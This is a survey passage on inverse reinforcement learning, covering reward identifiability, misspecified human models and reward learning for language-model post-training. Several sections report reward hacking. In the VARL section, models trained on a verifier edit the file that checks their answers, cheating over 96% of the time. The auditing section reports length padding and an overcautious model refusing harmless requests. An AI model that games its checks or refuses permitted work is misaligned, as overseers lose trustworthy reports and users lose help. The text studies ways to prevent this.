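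A small reward class helps only if the learner can work out what behaviour each reward implies, which requires a model of the environment or a way to practise in it. Such access also helps when the aim is a high return rather than an exact copy. If the true reward is in the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the learner's loss by twice the largest error in estimating the expert's return under any reward in the class, plus a term for the entropy bonus. For linear rewards, this bound falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it doesn't build up step by step as copying errors can. If a driver changes lanes at random and this doesn't affect the return under any reward in the class, cloning still has to learn how often the driver uses each lane, while IRL can ignore it.

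### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is more succinct than a policy depends on the reward class being much smaller than the policy class. This may not hold for language models, since developers often use the same large network for the reward and the policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why learning a reward first still helps.

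Their experiments use preferences instead of demonstrations. For each prompt, the data show which of two texts is better. The two-stage route fits a *reward model*, which gives each finished text a score, so that the probability of preferring text 1 to text 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(\text{text 2}) - r(\text{text 1})\big)}.$$

The indirect route learns a score for texts, then trains the language model to write texts with high scores. The direct route, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), replaces the score with the log-probability the language model gives the text, relative to the model before training. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward class contains exactly the scores that such log-probabilities can express, both routes lead to the same policy under ideal optimisation. They also prove a version for demonstrations. SPIN trains a model to score the expert's texts above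 its own. In a linear variant, the average update is the same as in behavioural cloning, because the model's own samples contribute nothing on average.

In practice, the two-stage route did better than the direct route when Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes used the same starting model, preferences and optimiser. In the two-stage route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers then trained the language model on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

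They considered several explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples add new information | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same preferences |
| The direct route strays too far from the starting model | Both routes had the same penalty for straying |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of examples barely changed the win rate |
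| Reward models make better use of varied data | A round of training with the reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the data came from a single model |

The last test gave a less clear result than the others. With data from a single model, the two-stage route matched DPO but did not beat it when both started from the original model. It helped only when run as an extra round after DPO.

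A fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better, turned out to be true. They predicted held-out preferences more accurately than scores built from log-probabilities, and were better at picking the best of many new summaries. But this doesn't explain why the same network, trained on the same data, learns one kind of score better than the other.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is simpler to learn than the policy, even when the network could represent either. In a maze, a few successful routes can be enough to learn that reaching the goal is good and walking through walls isn't. A policy also has to specify which way to turn in every cell. The log-probabilities of a soft-optimal policy are $Q$ values minus state values, so a method that fits them directly has to learn the consequences of each action along with the reward. Learning a simple reward first restricts the search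 to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

Reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best summaries about as well as larger reward models, which suggests that judging a summary is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks on which the advantage should disappear. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan, and an extra round with the reward model raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a reference written by a person. A model that can score this overlap exactly must encode the reference, so it could generate the reference directly. The extra round brought no improvement on this task.

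Both results fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the original preferences may already cover most of the good answers. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have failed to learn the score at all, and training on a poor reward wouldn't help however complicated the policy was. Neither experiment measured the complexity of a reward or a policy directly. The hypothesis predicts that the gap will close once there are enough preferences to determine the policy everywhere, but the gap stayed roughly constant up to the full size of the dataset.

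## When the expert does not behave as the model assumes

Suppose a person can take a reward worth 1 today or one worth 2 next week. They value delayed rewards at only 0.3 of their real worth, so they treat the later one as worth 0.6. If their choices are soft-optimal for these values, they take the immediate reward 60% of the time.

Now we fit the usual model of a noisily optimal expert, one who doesn't discount future rewards. To match the 60%, the fitted value of the smaller reward must be 0.4 higher than that of the larger one. This reproduces the person's choices exactly but gets the order of the rewards wrong. An assistant that used the fitted rewards to choose for the person would pick the smaller one even when both were available today.

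The soft-optimal model can fit almost any policy by using the policy's log-probabilities as the reward, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model of the expert is right. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, the fitted reward is still well defined when people don't decide in the assumed way, but it may not be the reward they act on.

Other choices can reveal the mistake. The table shows how often the person takes the larger reward.

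| Choice | Person | Fitted far-sighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Small today or large next week | 40% | 40% |
| Both today | 73% | 40% |
| Both next week | 57% | 40% |

Even this evidence isn't decisive if the reward can depend on the date of delivery. A far-sighted person who values the small reward at 1 today and 0.3 next week, and the large reward at 2 today and 0.6 next week, would make the same choices in all three rows.

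### Procrastination and long-term plans

In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a similar error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work subtracts 1 from her reward, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day. An optimal agent would therefore do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last possible day.

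They infer how much Alice values finishing under two models. One assumes she is optimal, with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, this model assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she does the work, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because under this model only noise can explain the whole sequence. The other model also allows hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate effort and rewards. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

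Choosing the model that predicts best can also mean choosing the wrong explanation. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but if small errors about the plan make it mispredict two days, it is less accurate than the wrong model. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the wrong model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task instead of taking the shortcut.

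### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

We could try to infer both the reward and how the expert chooses actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

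Every reward can explain the person's policy $\pi$ when paired with some planner, because a planner can output $\pi$ regardless of the reward. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because this is true even if we know what they would do in every state.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their argument has four steps:

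1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores its reward together with a reward of zero. Such pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A person who seeks what they like is therefore about as simple as one who seeks what they hate.
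4. A pair that matches our ordinary judgements about people has to specify many biases in detail, so it is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

The table applies this to the person with two rewards, leaving out the noise.

| Planner | Small and large reward | Small today or large next week | Both today, or both next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts delay, picks the best | 1 and 2 | Small | Large |
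| Far-sighted, picks the best | 2 and 1 | Small | Small |
| Discounts delay, picks the worst | −1 and −2 | Small | Large |
| Ignores rewards, repeats the recorded choices | 0 and 0 | Small | Large |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Small | Large |

The last column rules out the far-sighted planner with these rewards, but none of the others.

The first three steps depend on a programming language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest item in a list, are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. Even without the fourth step, the third means that simplicity can't determine whether the person likes or dislikes the rewards.

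They also consider other measures of simplicity, but counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs above, but we could replace them with pairs that use one trick in half of the states and another in the rest.

### Testing weaker assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring preferences may still be possible. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Since the result applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, would be enough to infer preferences.

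In the two-reward example, a little psychology goes a long way. Suppose we assume that the person favours better options, chooses with the usual noise, and multiplies every delayed reward by the same unknown factor $\delta$. The three observed frequencies then give

$$r_L - r_S = 1, \qquad r_S - \delta r_L = 0.4, \qquad \delta\,(r_L - r_S) = 0.3,$$

where $r_S$ and $r_L$ are the worth of the small and large rewards. The only solution is $\delta = 0.3$, $r_S = 1$ and $r_L = 2$, which is the truth.

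We could test part of this psychology by offering other rewards and delays, but no choice would show whether the factor of 0.3 is a mistake or a real preference for having things sooner. To settle that, we need a normative assumption as well as a psychological one. A helpful assistant should steer the person towards the larger reward next week if the factor is a mistake, but hand over the small reward today if it is a preference.

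The assumption that people favour better options can also fail. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but most people would say he is addicted. An analyst could add an exception for addiction, but that would rely on knowledge about people that isn't in the record of Bob's choices.

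Evidence about how someone reaches a decision might help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter her opponent, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to find out, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. For a human, we would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

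### Imitating an expert and surpassing one

Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, makes a related argument about using inferred preferences to control AI. To set aside every practical difficulty, he assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers even this easy version wide open.

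Christiano accepts that IRL is a powerful way to match an expert. But many important uses of AI require better decisions than any available expert makes, and a perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce that person's decisions, including the mistakes. To do better, a system needs an error model, which identifies the parts of the behaviour that are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because predicting behaviour accurately doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

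Christiano thinks a simple error model can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. The route-prediction results on taxi and Google Maps data fit this view. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's mistakes are much harder to describe.

Steinhardt and Evans agree that predicting people is different from learning their values, but they also see a problem for imitation. A system with the wrong explanation of the 99 boring days would fail to predict what the person does once the shortcut appeared. They mention that a system might learn values by predicting the choices people would make after long reflection instead of their everyday ones, if those choices are a reliable guide to what people value. This idea relies on a normative assumption about reflection, and turning it into a practical and safe algorithm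 is still difficult.

### Which errors about the expert are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a question the work above leaves open, which is how large an error in the model has to be before it matters. They cover the three most common models of the expert and assume unlimited data. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same optimal policies as the true one and, separately, by whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The table lists the errors about the expert that each model tolerates.

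| Assumed expert | Optimal policies still correct | Ranking of all policies still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Noisy choice on ordinary optimal values | Any expert who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Wrong noise level only |
| Soft-optimal | Any expert whose policy is soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one | Wrong noise level only |

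A wrong noise level is harmless because it mainly changes the scale of the inferred reward. The model in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, noisy choice based on ordinary values, also works for an expert who usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random. But it fails for the person with two rewards, who takes the worse option most often.

Assuming noisy choice on ordinary values can also lead to the wrong reward when the expert is soft-optimal. In the earlier stop-or-go example, suppose that each of the two actions in the second state is worth −0.5. Stopping is better, but a soft-optimal expert goes on 55% of the time because going on leads to more options. An analyst who assumed noisy choice on ordinary values would infer that going on was better.

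Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that with either one wrong, none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies, except that a wrong discount factor doesn't matter in environments where actions never affect the next state. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that even an arbitrarily small error can have a large effect. In the earlier paper, they had expected a small error to have a small effect but left the question open.

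The distance between two rewards can be measured on a scale from 0, where they rank policies identically, to a maximum of 1. If the model's discount factor or transitions are even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. Two rewards at that distance, written as vectors in a standard form, point 60 degrees apart.

Potential shaping can turn a tiny error in the assumed discount factor into a much larger error in the inferred reward. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.90 but we assume 0.91. We can add $0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the inferred reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. Under the true discount factor, this equals harmless shaping plus $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, the reward contains a bonus of 10 for entering that state.

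Errors in the assumed transition probabilities work in a similar way. If we believe that an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1,000 for one state and −1,000 for the other cancel. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, these rewards add 20 to the action's expected reward.

These are worst cases, and nothing in the data favours such large values. A penalty on large rewards would discourage them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward class might exclude them, but the class must then still contain the true reward.

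They also prove that, under all the usual noisy models, a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores the size of rewards. A person who picks A over B 50.02% of the time has the opposite ranking to one who picks A 49.98% of the time, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference. The measure counts this as a complete failure, although both people are almost indifferent.

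### Learning biases and beliefs with the reward

One response is to build known biases into the model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested many models from behavioural psychology. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate reduces them. So an imperfect model of human biases can still be useful, though there is no general guarantee.

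Another response is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar idea as promising, which is to start with a flexible planner that is noisily rational and then adapt it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is itself an assumption that the behaviour can't confirm, because it favours explanations in which people mostly seek what they value.

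The inferred reward can also be wrong if we make a wrong assumption about what the expert believes. Rawat and Rust explain that both economists and IRL researchers assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café, not knowing that it has already closed. If we assume they knew it was closed, we infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

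Even when we allow for uncertainty, different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behavior. Someone who values a drink at 4 and thinks the café has a 50% chance of being open has the same reason to go as someone who values it at 2 and is certain it is open. Asking people what they expect, or observing them when they clearly know the facts, could help separate beliefs from rewards.

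### Guarantees for imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers rewards without modelling how people make mistakes. The analyst states an upper limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits.

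The method requires rewards that sum to 1, so we rescale the true rewards to 1/3 and 2/3. The person who chooses the small reward 60% of the time then loses 0.2 on average. If we set 0.2 as the limit on this loss, the large reward could be worth anything from 0.5 less than the small one to 0.33 more. A second demonstrator, who takes the small reward 20% of the time, loses 0.067. Adding this limit narrows the range to between 0.083 less and 0.33 more. Neither demonstrator is optimal, but together they rule out most of the rewards that rank the two options wrongly.

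Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards. If a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared loss, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. A second guarantee holds even without near-optimal demonstrators, but only if the demonstrators' limits are tight enough to exclude every badly wrong reward. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the error of maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods stays fixed while the error bound for their own method shrinks towards zero.

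These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are correct. If we had declared a loss of 0.1 for the first person, the method would have excluded the true reward. Without knowing the reward, we may find it hard to say how much return a demonstrator loses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can't work it out from the demonstrations alone.

Villin and colleagues also extend their guarantees for choosing environments to experts who don't fit the model, for example because the assumed noise level is wrong. The bound on the learner's loss grows in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's worst cases, because Villin and colleagues assume known transitions and bounded weights on known features, and measure lost return instead of differences in ranking. The guarantee is useful for an expert who is nearly soft-optimal, but it allows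 a large loss for one with a strong, consistent bias.

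## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

Developers of language models also use demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with its reward missing. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". Transitions are therefore deterministic and known in advance, so nobody has to estimate them.

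Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, since it trains a model to give each token of the expert's answer a high probability, given the prompt and the expert's earlier tokens.

A language model, like a robot arm, has too many possible trajectories for the normalising constant to be computed exactly. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A vocabulary of that size allows about $10^{511}$ answers of 100 tokens.

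Demonstrations contain only good answers, whereas preference data, such as Swamy and colleagues used, also include worse ones. Methods that learn from demonstrations therefore need other answers for comparison, usually the model's own attempts.

### Early methods

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to text. For each token $a$ in the expert's answer, with $s$ the text before it and $s'$ the text including it, their method minimises

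$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

As in the original method, the first term is cloning and the second penalises large implied rewards. A language model computes $\pi$ from a score for each possible token, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves $\pi$ unchanged. The constant therefore has no effect on the cloning term, but it does affect the penalty because it changes $V(s)$.

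The method needs only the expert's text, not samples from the model. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues report that, in tests on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, IRL matched or outperformed cloning and produced more varied text. They also tried GAIL, which they kept stable by starting from a cloned model and adding the cloning loss to GAIL's objective.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes two other methods from 2024. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to distinguish a model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. They used the fine-tuned model's answers instead of the original demonstrations because a classifier might otherwise learn to recognise who wrote a text rather than what makes it good. They then used the classifier to pick the best of several answers, and left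 repeated adversarial training to future work.

The other method, by Li and colleagues, learns a reward and a policy jointly from demonstrations and preferences. It assumes that a good policy maximises reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, that policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

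where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The reward should make the expert's answers probable under this formula and also give preferred answers higher scores. The algorithm alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

Demonstrations and preference data can appear to disagree because of the choice of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model writes a polite email 20% of the time and a curt one 80% of the time, while the expert does the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, the polite email's reward must be $\ln 16$, or about 2.77, higher. Half of this gap cancels the reference model's bias toward curt emails, and the other half produces the expert's bias toward polite ones. Under the usual model of preferences, a gap of 2.77 predicts that people prefer the polite email 94% of the time. If they prefer it only 80% of the time, the preferences imply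 a gap of 1.39, and no single reward can match both kinds of data exactly. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ would remove the conflict, because the demonstrations would then also imply a gap of 1.39.

### PARED: a reward with eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues wanted a reward that people could inspect. Their method, PARED, uses only eight features of a complete answer:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model scores from 1 to 10;
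- the proportions of five topics, which an algorithm finds from the words in the answers;
- length in tokens.

A logistic classifier estimates the probability $D$ that an answer is a demonstration rather than the model's own. Its inputs are the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, which gives 44 weights. Training then works as follows:

1. Fit the classifier to the demonstrations and the starting model's answers to the same prompts.
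2. Sample new answers from the current model.
3. Refit the classifier, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to recent answers and their matching demonstrations.
4. Reward each new answer with $\log D$, update the model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and return to step 2.

The classifier cannot tell the two sets of answers apart once the averages of all 44 quantities match. This extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which would compare only the averages of the eight features. The restriction also limits what the model can learn, because if the demonstrations were accurate and the model's answers false, the classifier could detect the difference only if it affected one of the features, such as the helpfulness score.

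The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and 4,000 demonstrations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. One model learned to answer both audiences, with a separate classifier for each. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its verdict changed with the order.

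| Further training | From the original model | After fine-tuning on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best when applied after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it scored lower than fine-tuning alone and about the same as maximising the two quality scores. With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED reached 64.6% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after it, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

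When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, PARED scored 84.6% with or without fine-tuning first. They evaluated these models in a separate batch, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the 72.1% reflects the choice of features as much as the lack of fine-tuning.

The results also varied between models. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuning followed by PARED scored 61.8%, but fine-tuning followed by maximising the two quality scores reached 75.9%. For that model, learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features worked less well than assuming that more helpfulness and harmlessness were always better.

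It isn't clear that PARED improves the fine-tuned model by making it more like the expert. During PARED training, a measure of the distance between the Qwen model's features and the demonstrations' features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the win rate assigned by the judge model also increased. PARED may have raised the win rate without making the model imitate the demonstrations more closely. The study used only one judge model, and its confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

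### Reranking and the length shortcut

A learned reward can also select answers without further training. For each prompt, Wiliński and colleagues sampled 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and compared the highest-reward answer with another chosen at random. The highest-reward answer won 58.2% of the time. For adults it won 54.1% of the time, which is within the range that chance could produce.

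This gain is small given that the classifier ranked a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

Another of their tests suggests a second explanation. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstration instructions and the other with neutral ones, the figure for both audiences together fell from about 87% to 68%. Much of the classifier's success may therefore come from recognising GPT-5.1's style, which doesn't help it choose between answers from a single model.

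They also tested leaving out step 3 by fitting the classifier once and keeping it fixed. Its weights on length were positive, so longer answers scored as more likely to be demonstrations. Training started from the fine-tuned model, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. For adults, the weights on length and squared length alone would raise the predicted chance that an answer was a demonstration from 50% to 91% over that increase. By the end of training, the classifier ranked the model's answers above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time.

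With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate against the original model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the fixed classifier. Without length as a feature, refitting made little difference. Naming the features made this shortcut easy to diagnose, but people can only look for shortcuts among the features they chose.

### RARO: learning to reason from answers alone

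Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning first, but a dataset may contain only the expert's final answers. Cloning those answers exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that could lead to each one. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by using a reward that depends only on the question and the answer. Its method, RARO, lets the model find its own reasoning through reinforcement learning.

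The reward comes from a *critic*, which compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question and predicts which is the expert's. An earlier version judged one answer at a time. As the model improved, that critic's accuracy fell to chance, which made the reward random and the training unstable.

RARO's critic can also declare a tie. It gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and, for example, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is the better choice unless its chance of being right is above 55%. The model gets 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and perhaps 0.6 for a tie. Once the two answers are indistinguishable, the critic can declare a tie, which gives the model a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. A single language model both writes the answers and acts as the critic. Training the critic on past answers as well as new ones helps it remember earlier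 mistakes.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: combining four whole numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving general mathematics problems (DeepMath), and writing poems. The table compares RARO with reinforcement learning that uses a verifier, which checks answers automatically, and with the best of several other methods that don't use one, such as fine-tuning.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
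|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, wins against the expert's | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO performed almost as well as training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It fell further behind on DeepMath, where a critic may have to solve the problem to know which answer is right. GPT-5 judged the poetry, for which no verifier exists.

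The improvement on the smaller DeepMath model depended on three details of the method. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without past answers, to 35.9% when the critic didn't reason before deciding, and to 36.9% when it judged answers one at a time. All three accuracies are below that of the best other method.

The critic can also compare two of the model's own answers. Using it to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the smaller model's DeepMath accuracy to 53.6%. But its comparisons don't show what makes one answer better, and Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable critic to future work.

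### VARL: combining a verifier with demonstrations

A verifier may check only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be hard to read, or pass because the model altered the tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add demonstrations to cover what the verifier misses. In their method, VARL, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}(y \text{ passes the verifier}) \times D(\phi(y)).$$

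Here $D$ is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration, and $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, for example the final code without the reasoning before it. Multiplying by $D$ keeps the reward for a correct answer positive. If the multiplier were $\log D$, which PARED uses as its reward, a correct answer that looked nothing like a demonstration would get a negative reward, while a wrong answer would get zero.

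On a bug-fixing task with 22,000 human corrections, VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 65%. The model's edits were about as small as the human corrections. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to.

For short stories, a language model served as the verifier by comparing each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training only on the verifier's verdict gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much more alike. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's discriminator received summaries of the stories' plot, style and tone. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, which made the length of the model's stories swing up and down during training.

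The third test was a version of Countdown in which the model could edit the file that checked its answer. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and only about 1% of its answers gained credit by cheating. Training on the verifier alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

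Multiplying the two scores was also important because it gives a cheating answer about 0 when the discriminator recognises the cheating. Adding them would still give that answer about 1 for passing, which is more than an honest failure could get from the discriminator.

Matching the demonstrations doesn't fully explain why the model trained with VARL cheated only 1% of the time. o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for this task and cheated in 10% of them. Whenever the trained model cheated less often than that, an ideal discriminator would give cheating answers a high score, pushing the rate back up towards 10%. The 1% rate therefore probably depends on how this discriminator learned. Damani and colleagues say that their results don't imply VARL will always prevent cheating.

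### Auditing a trained model

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the expert and infer the reward it learned to optimize. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both models with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The new reward used a single linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation.

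The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of sentences as toxic or non-toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues also tested the rewards by using them to train new models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the original reward had barely reduced it either, so this was a weak test.

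The classification result is weak evidence about the models' objectives. The training pairs were toxic and non-toxic by construction, so the method would have produced a toxicity classifier whatever the trained model had learned. The rewards also differed even when they classified about equally well. Of eight good rewards for the smaller model, some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because developers can choose among the rewards, but an auditor can't tell from the data which reward the model follows.

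Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after training without labelling them good or bad. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one. They then fit a reward $R$ that identifies the trained model's answer:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model}) = \frac{\exp R(x, y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x, y_j)}.$$

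If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, this probability is $e^2/(e^2 + 4)$, or 65%. With enough data, the best score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the fraction, so the method doesn't need to sum over all possible answers.

To check the results, Beigi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of five known rewards, then tried to recover those rewards. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean the judge had no preference.

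They then broke the recovered reward into many small features to look for *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. In a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. Retraining an overcautious model with a penalty on such features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. This is good evidence that the recovered reward contains information useful for changing the model's behaviour.

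The recovered reward is weaker evidence about the model's real objective, because the ratio of new to old probabilities exists however the model changed. If developers fine-tuned a model to talk like a pirate, the same method would recover a reward for pirate talk, even though the training used no reward. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can explain the same policy, and aim only for one that explains the change in behaviour.

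Agreement with the training reward doesn't settle the question either. Suppose an auditor tests a model on questions where the user's stated belief is always correct. A reward for accuracy and a reward for agreeing with the user would fit its answers equally well, and new models trained on either could pass a comparison on similar questions. Only questions where the user is wrong would distinguish the two rewards, so the auditor has to suspect the problem before choosing the prompts. The search for hacking features has a similar limitation, because it starts from roughly 100 to 500 examples someone has already identified as hacking.
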